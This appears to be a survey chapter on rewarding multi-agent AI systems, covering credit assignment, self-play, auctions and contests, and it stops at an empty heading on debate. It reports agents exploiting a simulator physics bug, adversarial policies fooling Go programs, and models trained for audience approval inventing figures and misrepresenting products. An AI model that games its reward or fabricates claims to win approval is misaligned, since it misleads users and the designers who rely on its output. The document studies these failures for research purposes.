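Difference rewards do not solve every coordination problem. With equal sites, if A and B both notice that site 3 is free and move there at the same time, each earns 0 again. They have to move one at a time or with some randomness.

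### The Shapley value

The equal split is an instance of a much older method of sharing credit, the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) gives the formula as

*φᵢ* = Σ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum runs over every group *S* of agents that excludes *i*, and *v*(*S*) is what that group achieves alone. *Shapley-Coop* (2025), which applies the value to self-interested LLM agents, explains the weights as random orders of arrival. Each agent gets credit for what it adds when it arrives, averaged over all orders. At site 1, whichever of A and B arrives first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each averages 0.5.

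Shapley shares give 0 to an agent that never adds anything and equal amounts to agents that contribute equally, and they sum to the group result. In the example with equal sites they sum to 2, while the difference rewards sum to only 1. The total matters when the rewards are real money to be divided among the agents' owners. A designer who uses rewards only as training signals doesn't need them to sum to the group result, and in the example with unequal sites, using Shapley shares would make the group lose a site.

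The Shapley value takes a lot of computation because it needs the result for every possible subgroup of agents. For ten agents, that means 1,024 evaluations, compared with eleven for difference rewards (one for the full group and one with each agent removed).

### Learning the credit instead of computing it

Even eleven evaluations may be too many if each takes a long simulation. A counterfactual baseline replaces the reruns with a learned estimate. The best-known version is COMA, which Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. During training, a central program called a critic learns *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total team reward to expect after joint action *a* in state *s*. COMA then scores an agent's action against the average over everything the agent might have done in its place:

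*Aᵢ* = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − Σ *πᵢ*(*a*′) *Q*(*s*, (*a*₋ᵢ, *a*′))

The sum runs over agent *i*'s possible actions *a*′, *πᵢ*(*a*′) is the probability that the agent takes action *a*′, and the other agents' actions stay fixed. Suppose all sites are equally valuable, B is at site 1, C is at site 2, and A picks each of the three sites with probability 1/3. The group covers two sites if A picks site 1 or 2 and three if A picks site 3, for an average of 2.33. A's credit is therefore +0.67 for choosing site 3 and −0.33 for choosing either of the others. The method does not require defining what it means to "remove" an agent, but any error in the critic becomes an error in the credit.

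Value decomposition, which Sunehag and colleagues published in the same year, learns a separate value for each agent's action and requires the values to add up to the team's:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ≈ *Q*₁(*o*₁, *a*₁) + … + *Qₙ*(*oₙ*, *aₙ*)

Here *oᵢ* is what agent *i* observes. If each agent picks its own highest-valued action, the sum is also at its highest, so the agents can act separately after training. But a sum cannot represent redundancy. If C stays at site 2 while A and B each choose between sites 1 and 3, the group covers 3 sites when A and B choose differently and 2 when they choose the same one. If training samples all four combinations equally often, the best-fitting sum is 2.5 for every combination, and neither agent learns to prefer either site. Later variants allow more flexible combinations than a sum.

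### What theory guarantees

The second term of the difference reward, *G*(*a*₋ᵢ), does not depend on what agent *i* does, so when *i* alone changes its action, its reward changes by exactly as much as the group result *G*. This makes *G* what game theorists call a potential function. If agents take turns switching to actions that increase their own rewards, *G* rises with every switch, and since there are finitely many joint actions, the process must stop at a Nash equilibrium. The joint action with the highest *G* is also an equilibrium, because no agent can improve on it by changing only its own action.

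A team reward has the same property, so it has exactly the same equilibria. Difference rewards make the signal cleaner but do not remove any bad equilibrium. For example, two robots that must both lift to move a box can both stand idle, because if only one lifts, both schemes still give each robot a reward of 0.

Vetta (2002) showed that such total failure is impossible if the group result has diminishing returns, meaning that an agent adds less when more of the others are already at work, and if no agent lowers the result by joining in. Every equilibrium then reaches at least half of the best possible result. The proof starts from an equilibrium with group result *G* and adds each agent's action from the best joint plan on top, one at a time. Because of diminishing returns, each addition raises the result by at most what the agent would earn by switching to that action. In equilibrium, no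 agent can earn more by switching, and the agents' difference rewards sum to at most *G*. The additions therefore add at most *G* in total, so the best plan achieves at most 2*G*.

A small example shows that the group can lose half of the value it could achieve. Agent A can cover site 1 or site 2, each worth 1, while agent B can reach only site 1. If A is at site 1 and B is idle, A gains nothing by moving to site 2 and B gains nothing by joining A, so site 2 stays uncovered and the group gets 1 instead of 2.

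An equal split would move this group out of its bad arrangement. B would receive 0.5 for going to site 1, which would cut A's reward there to 0.5, and A would leave for site 2. In the earlier example, however, the equal split kept A from moving to the least valuable site, so the best joint action was not an equilibrium. Rewarding agents for redundant work can therefore move a group out of a bad arrangement or draw agents away from a good one.

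Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden later proved that this trade-off is unavoidable in a broad class of coverage problems where an agent's reward at a site depends only on the site's value and the number of agents there. With difference rewards, the best equilibrium is always optimal, but the worst may reach only half the optimum. The rule with the best worst-case guarantee, which Gairing described in 2009, gives each of two agents at a site about 42% of the site's value. It raises the guarantee from 50% to about 63% of the optimum, but even the best equilibrium may reach only 63%. A designer who can train many times and keep the best group therefore has reason to prefer difference rewards, while one who has to accept whatever equilibrium the agents reach has more use for the higher guarantee.

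### Credit in teams of language models

Reasoning tasks often lack diminishing returns, since a plan may be worthless until another agent carries it out. The guarantee of one half then no longer holds, but difference rewards still show whether an agent helped. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies difference rewards to a pair of agents in which a Thinker writes out reasoning and a Solver uses it to answer. The Thinker's credit is the pair's score minus the Solver's score when working alone. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the Thinker earns 1 when it turns a wrong answer into a correct one, 0 when it makes no difference, and −1 when it misleads a Solver that would have been right. The pair cannot answer without the Solver, so the Solver's reward combines the pair's score and its solo score.

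The evidence so far supports a modest and unreliable gain from this credit over a team reward. With one training algorithm, the credit improved MATH500 scores for all four base models, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points, or 5 to 11 problems. On AMC23, a set of 40 problems, it raised Llama 3.1 8B from 25% to 35% but lowered Qwen2.5 7B from 57.5% to 45%. With a second algorithm, Olmo 3 7B scored 84.4% on MATH500 with the credit and 87.0% with a team reward. The method also used more computation than the team reward because of the extra solo runs.

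Larger teams raise the question of how to credit the agent that hands out the work. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) described turning Shapley shares into training signals for LLM teams as an open challenge. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) proposed a scheme for a planner with several workers. Each worker's credit is the team's score minus the score without that worker, and the planner gets a fraction of the average positive credit among its workers. The paper presents this as an approximation of the Shapley value, but leaving out one agent at a time gives the difference reward, which can be far from the Shapley value. If two workers both find the decisive fact, each gets a credit of 0, so the planner also gets 0 from this part of its reward, even though the team succeeded.

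All such methods depend on rerunning the system with something removed. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that this is computationally demanding and unstable in large LLM workflows. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found only one method, among those it reviewed, that estimates counterfactual credit for individual messages, and that method needs more computation as the number of messages grows.

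Zhang and colleagues credit each step without generating new conversations. They hide the step from the model, measure how much the probability of the next step changes, and average the result over similar steps in other conversations. They also stop dividing by the number of turns and reward the reasoning agent for discarding its earlier work when that helps. Across seven maths benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 58.4%, against 52.0% for ReMA and 55.1% for a single trained agent. Dropping any one of the three changes lowered the scores. Influence is an imperfect measure of contribution because a confident mistake can influence everything after it, so the reward for the final answer has to correct for that.

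### A public goods reward for a chain of models

A pure team reward ignores what each agent's effort costs. A designer who pays for every token may want to charge agents for the tokens they use, but this brings back the incentive to free ride. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, designed a reward called MAC-SPGG to counter this. Language models act in sequence, each building on earlier output, and agent *i* receives

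*Rᵢ* = −*ℓᵢ* + (*ρ*/*n*) × *C* − *P* × [1 if *C* < *B*] + *γ* × (*cᵢ*/*B*) × *C*

Here *ℓᵢ* is the agent's cost, *cᵢ* is the quality score of its own output, and *C* is the score of the last agent's output, which serves as the group result. All agents share a return set by *ρ* and incur a penalty *P* if the result falls below a threshold *B*. The last term is a bonus, set by *γ*, that grows with both the agent's own score and the group's. Unlike a difference reward, this bonus rewards good work even when it is redundant.

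Liang and colleagues prove that, for large enough *ρ*, *γ* and *P*, the game has a unique subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that each agent's plan is its best choice at every point in the sequence. In this equilibrium every agent contributes and the task succeeds. The result depends heavily on the conditions. One of them requires *ρ*/*n* to exceed the highest marginal cost of quality, so the last agent, whose score is the group result, gains from doing its best even without the bonus. This resembles a public goods game whose multiplier exceeds the number of players, where no dilemma exists. The proof also assumes that every agent must contribute something. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in an earlier version that the equilibrium depends on this assumption as well as on the reward.

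In the experiments, a small trained policy chose settings to guide each of three models: SmolLM2 1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The chain reached 95% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, when each model received only its predecessor's output. Qwen3 alone reached 92% with a few worked examples in its prompt, and a majority vote reached 84%. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the chain scored 75% and the vote 71%. Order mattered because the last model writes the answer, and chains that ended with the smallest model scored only 61% to 72% on GSM8K.

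Without MAC-SPGG, the same three models in a slightly different order scored 79% on GSM8K, far below Qwen3 alone. With it, they scored 93%. However, there was no comparison with the same policies trained on a plain team reward, so the results do not show how much of the gain came from the public goods incentives and how much from training of any kind.

### An economy of agents

Agents can also produce a team result without any team reward. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), a project from Harvard's Kempner Institute, pays agents through a chain of auctions. Each agent consists of two prompts, a fixed bid and some virtual money. One prompt determines when the agent should act, and the other determines what it does. At each step, the highest bidder among the agents whose first prompt calls for action wins the auction, pays its bid to the previous winner, and acts. The last agent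 to act collects the reward for the result.

Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor 5 and a verifier 8, and a correct answer pays 10. The planner pays 2 to the house and receives 5, the executor pays 5 and receives 8, and the verifier pays 8 and receives 10. Their profits are 3, 3 and 2. If the answer is wrong, the verifier loses 8 while the other two still profit. They lose income later if the verifier keeps buying bad drafts and goes bankrupt. A replacement with no rivals starts with a bid near zero, so the executor receives less.

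Agents also pay rent, which removes those that never act. The system replaces removed agents with variations on the richest agents and corrected versions of failed ones. Each newcomer bids slightly above its competitors, so it wins at least one auction and gets a trial. Qi and colleagues show that if bids match the value of the work still to come, each payment reflects what the agent added, given the order in which the agents worked. The Shapley value would average that contribution over all possible orders. Bankruptcy also removes agents that consistently overbid, but a colluding group can survive if its income from outsiders covers what it pays them.

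On MATH, a larger set of competition problems, a society of Llama 3.1 8B agents improved from 15.9% to 57.0%. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), the institute's own account, compares this with 51.9% for a single agent using the same model. The society started low because the researchers limited each of its agents to between 64 and 256 tokens of output, a restriction the single agent did not have. The 57.0% was the society's best result, and its mean was 43.9%, below the single agent's score. If this mean includes scores from early in training, as it does in the project's science experiment, it understates the finished system's performance. The researchers have not yet compared societies with single models on equal computing budgets.

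On a set of financial research tasks, the full system averaged 52.5%. The average fell to 48.0% without the auctions, and to 26.0% when failed agents were no longer replaced with corrected versions. The test had only 20 tasks, so the auctions' effect was less than one task. Selection among prompts may matter more than the payments within each task, although the payments decide which agents survive. The market preserved specialisation. When the researchers added an agent with access to every tool, it spread briefly and then shrank back to a single copy, while agents with one tool each multiplied.

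Qi and colleagues also tried letting the language models set their own bids, but the fixed rule worked best. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), Struski, Swistak and colleagues found a similar weakness when they replaced the human traders in classic market experiments with LLM agents. Prices approached equilibrium more slowly than in human markets or not at all, and trades were less efficient. Training may help, since in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), auctions among agents that learned bidding strategies led to more solved maths problems than prompting a model to assign the work, at a similar cost.

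## Using competition to train capable agents

In *Economy of Minds*, agents compete in auctions for the next piece of work. Designers more often use competition to train agents. Two agents play a game against each other, and the designer wants the skill they gain by competing, regardless of who wins.

### Why a rival helps

A fixed set of exercises stops being useful once an agent can do all of them. A rival that is also learning creates new problems for the agent as it improves. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues showed this with a game of hide-and-seek in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2020). In a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps, they rewarded hiders for staying out of sight and seekers for keeping them in view, but gave no direct reward for using the boxes or ramps. The hiders learned to barricade themselves behind boxes. The seekers then learned to climb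 over the barricades with ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps in place before hiding.

Cooperative rewards can have the opposite effect and make the problem easier. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents to play the video game Pong, in which each agent controls a paddle. An agent always lost 1 for missing the ball. The researchers varied what the other agent received for scoring, from +1, which makes the game zero-sum, to −1, which gives the agents a common interest in keeping the ball in play:

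| Reward for scoring | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per paddle hit | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| +0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −1 | 654.7 | 0.01 | 393 |

The figure of 654.7 is an average over very different rallies, some of which could have gone on forever. In the endless rallies, both agents moved to the top edge and hit the ball straight across. They cooperated by keeping the ball easy to return, so neither had much reason to learn to return difficult shots. The rewards also affected serving times. When the reward for scoring was zero or negative, playing could only bring penalties, so the agents stopped serving except when the training software picked that action at random. Tampuu and colleagues did not play the cooperative agents against the competitive ones, so the long rallies are evidence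 of cooperation rather than of greater skill.

### What an equilibrium guarantees

Competition between two agents is also attractive because, in a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average payoff against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, an agent that picks each move with probability 1/3 averages 0 however its opponent plays.

Suppose agents A and B are at a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game, where A averages *v* and B averages −*v*. B cannot average more than −*v* by changing its strategy, so if A keeps its strategy, A averages at least *v* whatever B does. However, A may not do as well as possible against a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy only breaks even on average against an agent that always plays rock, even though always playing paper would beat that agent every time.

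In a three-player game, A can lose even if B doesn't gain, because A's losses can go to the third player. Suppose agents A, B and C each choose heads or tails, and if one differs from the other two, it pays 1 to each of them. It is an equilibrium for all three to toss fair coins, and each then averages 0. But if A and B always choose heads while C keeps tossing a coin, C is the odd one out half the time and loses 1 a round on average. A and B could do this without conspiring, because it is also an equilibrium for all three to choose heads. If A and B do coordinate, and pick the same side at random each round, C loses 1 a round on average whatever it does. To perfect an agent for games like this one, a designer has to consider which other agents it will meet.

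### Self-play, step by step

In self-play, an agent trains against current or past copies of itself. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, applied it to language models as follows:

1. One model takes both seats in a two-player game, with a prompt that states which player it is.
2. The model writes out its reasoning and a move at each turn until the game ends.
3. The game's rules score the result as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.
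4. The training algorithm subtracts the average result for that seat in that game. If the first player averages 0.4, a win counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4.
5. The algorithm makes responses from better-than-average results more likely and the others less likely.
6. The updated model takes both seats, and the process repeats.

Step 4 matters because many games favour one seat, so a win from that seat is weak evidence of good play. When Liu and colleagues left this step out, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

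Throughout self-play training, the model won between 50% and 52% of its games against its own version from 16 steps earlier, so it always faced an opponent of about its own strength. But we cannot tell from this win rate whether self-play was working, because an agent that had stopped improving would also win about half its games.

### Cycling and leagues

Each new agent can beat the one before it without being a better player overall. Suppose the first agent in a series always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors. Training against it produces an agent that always plays paper, training against that one produces an agent that always plays scissors, and a third round of training produces the original rock player again.

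Fictitious play avoids this by training each new agent against the average of all past ones. If the record of past agents contains one rock and one paper, the best reply is paper, which beats the first and draws with the second. Scissors becomes the best reply only when papers sufficiently outnumber rocks. The agents still switch between moves, but each move's share of the record approaches 1/3. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the record approaches an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. The newest agent still plays a single move, so the designer has to deploy a random draw from the record or train one network to imitate the record's mix of moves.

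Drawing at random from the naive cycle would also give equal shares of rock, paper and scissors, but this matches the equilibrium only because the game is symmetrical. Suppose a win with rock earns 2 points instead of 1, and the loser loses 2. The naive cycle stays the same, but the equilibrium becomes one quarter rock, half paper and one quarter scissors. An opponent that always plays rock would gain an average of 1/3 of a point per game against the naive mixture and nothing against the equilibrium.

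In a large game, nobody can compute exact best replies or train against every past agent. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) lists the usual substitutes, including sampling opponents from earlier in training and training a whole population at once. League training combines these two. Vinyals and colleagues used it in 2019 for AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Their main agents trained against a growing pool of past agents and played more games against the ones that beat them. Other agents, called exploiters, trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the pool as a whole, so that the main agents could learn to correct them. The exploiters did not have to play well in general. AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

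Cycles like the one in rock-paper-scissors also occur among far more complicated agents. In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) held a tournament among ten trained teams in a simulated game of two-a-side soccer. Team A won or drew 59.7% of its matches against B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A. Elo, which gives each player a single rating based on its results, ranked B first and A fifth and predicted that B would beat A 62% of the time. Single ratings cannot represent a cycle. They also depend on who else is in the tournament, since adding more scissors players raises the rating of rock. The researchers therefore measured progress against all three teams, weighting them according to an equilibrium of the tournament.

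The same experiments showed that competition between teams can produce cooperation within them. A population of 32 agents learned from matches with randomly drawn teammates and opponents. Besides rewards for goals, each agent earned small rewards for moving towards the ball and sending it towards the goal. These individual rewards help beginners but can make both teammates chase the ball. The researchers used match results to set how much each reward counted. An agent that lost too often to another copied the stronger agent's network and took on its reward weights with some random changes.

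Over training, the weight on the reward for moving towards the ball fell quickly, teammates spread out, and long passes became as common as long interceptions. In a test that placed a teammate to one side, early agents always kept the ball, while later ones passed it. Competition was also used to choose the rewards, and it favoured those that aligned each agent's interests more closely with its team's.

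### Self-play with language models

Researchers train language models on simple games in the hope that the reasoning will carry over to other tasks. Liu and colleagues trained models on noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker and a simple negotiation game, then tested them on eight benchmarks of maths and general reasoning. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Models with more prior training gained much less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 23.9% to 25.9%, and a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 60.4% to 61.8%.

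Some of the gain comes from learning from games, even without an opponent. Training Qwen3-4B-Base only to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised its score to 39.7%, which accounts for more than half of the improvement. The rest of the gain is better evidence for self-play, which experiments with fixed opponents also support. A model that trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning scores stopped improving once it had found ways to exploit that opponent. Training against an opponent that moved at random made the model worse.

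*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with fixed opponents. A model trained against a fixed expert at noughts and crosses played that game better than one trained by self-play, scoring 88.0 when it moved first, compared with 75.3 for the self-play model. But in Connect Four, which it had never played, it scored 20.4, compared with 30.7 for the self-play model. A model trained against a fixed expert in three-card poker scored zero in every other game, including another form of poker.

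A later study makes the contribution of self-play look smaller. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, had a language model write 26 new zero-sum games to add to the original three. They first trained models to imitate a larger model's games and then continued with self-play, using either the seat averages from SPIRAL or a new method that also draws on results from similar games. The table gives average scores on 13 benchmarks, together with a control that imitated the larger model's solutions to ordinary reasoning problems:

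| Model | Untrained | Imitation: ordinary problems | Imitation: games | Games, then self-play with seat averages | Games, then self-play with new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 70.3 | 72.0 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 47.9 | 47.3 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 65.1 | 64.9 | 65.4 |

Imitation produced most of the improvement, and self-play with the new method added 0.3 to 2.8 points. Self-play with seat averages made two of the four models slightly worse. Ordinary problems were almost as useful as games for Qwen3-4B-Base and much more useful for Mistral-Nemo. The self-play controls varied the games and the averaging method but did not include reinforcement learning on ordinary problems, so competition may not have caused even the smaller gain from self-play.

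Training agents to win can also teach them habits that are useful only in the game. *Stratagem* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a poker player that folds because it holds the lowest card with one that lists the possible cases and computes the expected value of each. Both may win, and a reward for winning reinforces both equally, but only the second habit helps with maths problems. When Feng and colleagues reran SPIRAL with its official code, Qwen3-4B-Base's score on the AMC23 maths problems fell from 50% before training to 45% after. The original experiment reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. The drop is only two problems, but the difference between the two results is a reason to treat the size of the gain as uncertain.

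All these studies used two-player games and models with at most about 12 billion parameters. They are weak evidence about how much a frontier model, which has already had extensive training in reasoning, would gain.

### Losing to unfamiliar opponents

The two-player guarantee holds for an equilibrium strategy, but training may stop well short of one. A rock-paper-scissors agent that picks rock 40% of the time and each other move 30% of the time breaks even against itself but loses an average of 0.1 a game to an opponent that always plays paper. A policy's exploitability is the most it can lose to any opponent, relative to what an equilibrium strategy guarantees. In a large game, the practical way to estimate exploitability is to freeze the agent and train an opponent to beat it.

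In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. The opponents did not play Go well, but they won more than 97% of their games by leading KataGo into serious blunders that it did not make against strong players. The same strategy worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts could learn to use it without a computer's help.

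KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the losing positions to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. The extra examples stopped the original opponent, but after further training that opponent used a slight variation on its old strategy and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. The second defence alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The final defender could beat the earlier attackers, but a new attacker trained with less than 5% as much computing power won 81% of games against it at a moderate search setting. The third defence, a different type of neural network, did not remove the weakness either.

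The defences made successful attacks harder to find, especially when the program searched more deeply before each move, but none of the three withstood newly trained opponents. Most of the successful attacks exploited the same basic misjudgement about whether certain groups of stones were safe, a mistake that human amateurs easily learn to avoid.

Tseng and colleagues ruled out the type of network as the cause of the weakness and suspect self-play itself, though they did not test this explanation directly. An agent that meets only opponents with its own strength and its own way of evaluating positions may never see a position that both sides misjudge. This would explain why the weakness is narrow, since more games between near-identical players would mostly add experience of positions that they already handle well.

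### When competition is a good choice

Agents trained to win tend to exploit flaws in whatever decides the winner, so the rules need to be hard to exploit. In hide-and-seek, seekers eventually learned to stand on a box and move it around, which carried them over the hiders' walls. This relied on a fault in the simulated physics, so the skill would be useless outside the simulator. Li and colleagues guard against such faults in their machine-written games by keeping the code that assigns rewards fixed, so the model that writes a game cannot change it. A second model then writes its own version of the game from the same description, and the system rejects the game if the two versions ever produce different outcomes. These checks are possible because the rules decide who wins, and they have no equivalent in contests that depend on the opinion of a judge or an audience.

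Winning also has to require the skill the designer wants. Soccer rewards teamwork, because teams that pass well score more goals. It is less clear whether zero-sum games prepare a model to work with others. Yuan and colleagues trained some models on competitive games, such as poker, and others on Hanabi, a cooperative card game, then tested them in a system where agents solve problems together. They conclude that cooperative training helps most in such a system, but the poker and Hanabi specialists both averaged 81.5%, up from 79.1% without training. A model trained on all the games did best by a small margin, at 82.2%. On this evidence, competitive training did not damage cooperation.

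Agents also need to train on a wide range of opponents and situations. Li and colleagues held the amount of training data constant and found that Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 59.1% when trained on four families of games and 63.5% when trained on 23. KataGo did not gain in the same way from nine rounds of training against new attackers, since all of them used versions of one strategy. A designer therefore needs opponents that differ in kind, for example because they started from different policies or trained for different goals. It also helps to keep some opponents out of training and use them for testing, since an agent's record against opponents it trained with is a poor guide to how it will do against new ones.

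## When agents compete for approval, rank or survival

In Go, fixed rules determine who wins and limit what players can do to each other. Agents that compete for customers, votes or a place on a team often have no such rules. An agent rewarded for its rank can gain by making its rivals do worse as well as by doing better itself. If agents are rewarded for approval, they can gain by doing good work, but also by flattering the judge or making false claims.

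### A prize for coming first

Economists call a contest with fixed prizes for each rank a tournament. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1979) compares tournaments with piece rates, which pay a fixed amount per unit of output. In its model, output depends partly on how much a worker invests in skill and partly on luck, and the worker with the higher output wins regardless of the margin. If workers care only about their average earnings, the right prizes make them invest exactly as much as the best piece rate would. A tournament is cheaper when it is easier to see who did better than to measure what each worker produced. Designers who use a language model as a grader often face this situation, because picking the better of two essays is easier than scoring each one reliably.

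Suppose two agents produce units worth 1 each to the designer. Producing *e* units costs an agent *e*²/20, so each further unit costs more than the last. The winner gets 20 and the loser nothing. With equal output, each agent has a 50% chance of winning, and each unit it leads by adds 5 percentage points. One more unit therefore adds 20 × 0.05 = 1 to an agent's expected prize, just as a piece rate of 1 would. Each agent produces 10 units, because any further unit would cost more than the 1 it adds.

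Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, considered workers who can also harm one another's output. Suppose that destroying *s* of the rival's units costs *s*²/4. Removing a unit from the rival widens the lead as much as adding one, so it is also worth 1, and each agent destroys 2 units:

| Prizes | Sabotage possible | Produced by each | Destroyed by each | Total output left | Total cost | Net value |
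|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 0 | No | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 and 0 | Yes | 10 | 2 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| 15 and 5 | Yes | 5 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 5 |

Sabotage gives neither agent an advantage, since each still wins half the time, but it cuts the net value from 10 to 4. A piece rate would avoid the problem because destroying a rival's unit would earn nothing. If pay has to depend on rank, Lazear's remedy is to narrow the gap between the prizes. This can help because agents with less to win destroy less, though they also work less, as the last row shows. In this example, a gap of about 13 gives the highest net value, 5.3.

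Contest designers don't need to narrow the gap between prizes if sabotage is sufficiently ineffective or costly. *Contests with multiplicative sabotage effect* finds that equally matched contestants can still reach Lazear and Rosen's ideal outcome under those conditions. In the paper's example, an expected fine of 1 per destroyed unit would stop sabotage completely.

*Sabotage in Contests*, a survey of the economic literature by Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), reports that laboratory experiments and data from sport confirm that people sabotage rivals. Other field evidence is scarce because saboteurs rarely leave records. As examples of mild sabotage, the survey describes Microsoft employees who withheld information from colleagues when they were ranked against each other, and an Australian study in which employees helped each other less when their pay depended on relative performance. A designer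 who ranks coding agents by finished tasks might therefore see unanswered questions and missing documentation long before seeing any deleted files.

Chowdhury and Gürtler also conclude that saboteurs mostly target the most able contestants, and that the prospect of sabotage discourages effort and may keep the best contestants away. In larger contests, an agent that sabotages one rival also helps all the others. Sabotage therefore becomes a kind of public good among the remaining contestants, and each has less reason to commit it.

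Relative pay can also fail because people are considerate. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005), in *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*, studied fruit pickers whose pay depended on how their output compared with that of others in the field, so a fast picker lowered everyone else's pay. The average picker was at least 50% more productive under piece rates, which the researchers attribute to pickers holding back under relative pay to spare their colleagues. From the farm's point of view, this was a form of tacit collusion. Agents that give no weight to others' payoffs would not have this reason to hold back, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about AI systems. However, the study does show that a contest need not bring out more effort than a piece rate.

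### Training models to win over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what a prize for approval does to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The prompts told them to stay faithful to the source. Training had three steps:

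1. The model writes two messages from the same source.
2. Twenty simulated customers, voters or readers each choose one. GPT-4o-mini plays all of them from short character sketches, one of which describes Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.
3. Training makes the model more likely to write the message that the majority chose, along with the reasoning that led to it.

A second version also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then compared each trained model with its untrained version on new sources, and had GPT-4o check the messages for several faults. In the table, a gain is the number of percentage points by which the trained model's win rate exceeded 50%, and the fault rates are percentages of all messages:

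| Task and model | Fault | Gain: choices only | Gain: with comments | Fault rate before | After: choices only | After: with comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | Misrepresentation | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| Sales, Llama | Misrepresentation | 6.3 | 5.9 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections, Qwen | Disinformation | 2.4 | 3.0 | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| Elections, Llama | Disinformation | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
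| Social media, Qwen | Disinformation | 5.4 | 7.5 | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| Social media, Llama | Disinformation | 2.8 | 2.4 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

Some of these increases are large in relative terms but small in absolute terms. When Qwen trained only on choices, its misrepresentation rate rose by 57%, or about five more pitches per thousand. Its disinformation rate on social media nearly tripled, but from a low base. Populist language was much more common from the start, and rose from 26.7% to about 30% of Qwen's speeches. "Disinformation" here means any figure that does not appear in the source. For example, one post said a bombing killed 80 people when the article reported at least 78 deaths. In the sales task, one pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description never mentioned the material.

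Winning and dishonesty did not always rise together. Llama's social media posts became more popular while their disinformation rate fell by 15% to 29%. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57% with almost no gain in sales. Some of this is hard to see in the paper's abstract, which combines results from different models. It pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the first figure is Llama's and the second is Qwen's, from a run in which Qwen gained only 2.4 points.

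The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation and populism again rose, by an average of 18% and 19% respectively. Disinformation in campaign speeches did not rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. Only 38 people made these choices, but the statistical test treats the choices as independent, so the result is less certain than it appears. It also doesn't show that false claims persuaded them. El and Zou did not train a control model on randomly chosen messages, so fine-tuning of any kind may have caused some of the increase in faults.

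Even so, the experiment shows how rewarding approval can also reward dishonesty. The simulated customers saw two pitches and no product description, so they could not tell that the silicone was invented. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise fabrications because they have other sources of information. An agent working alone would also have an incentive to exaggerate if its reward depended on an uninformed audience's ratings.

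### A debate with a threat of removal

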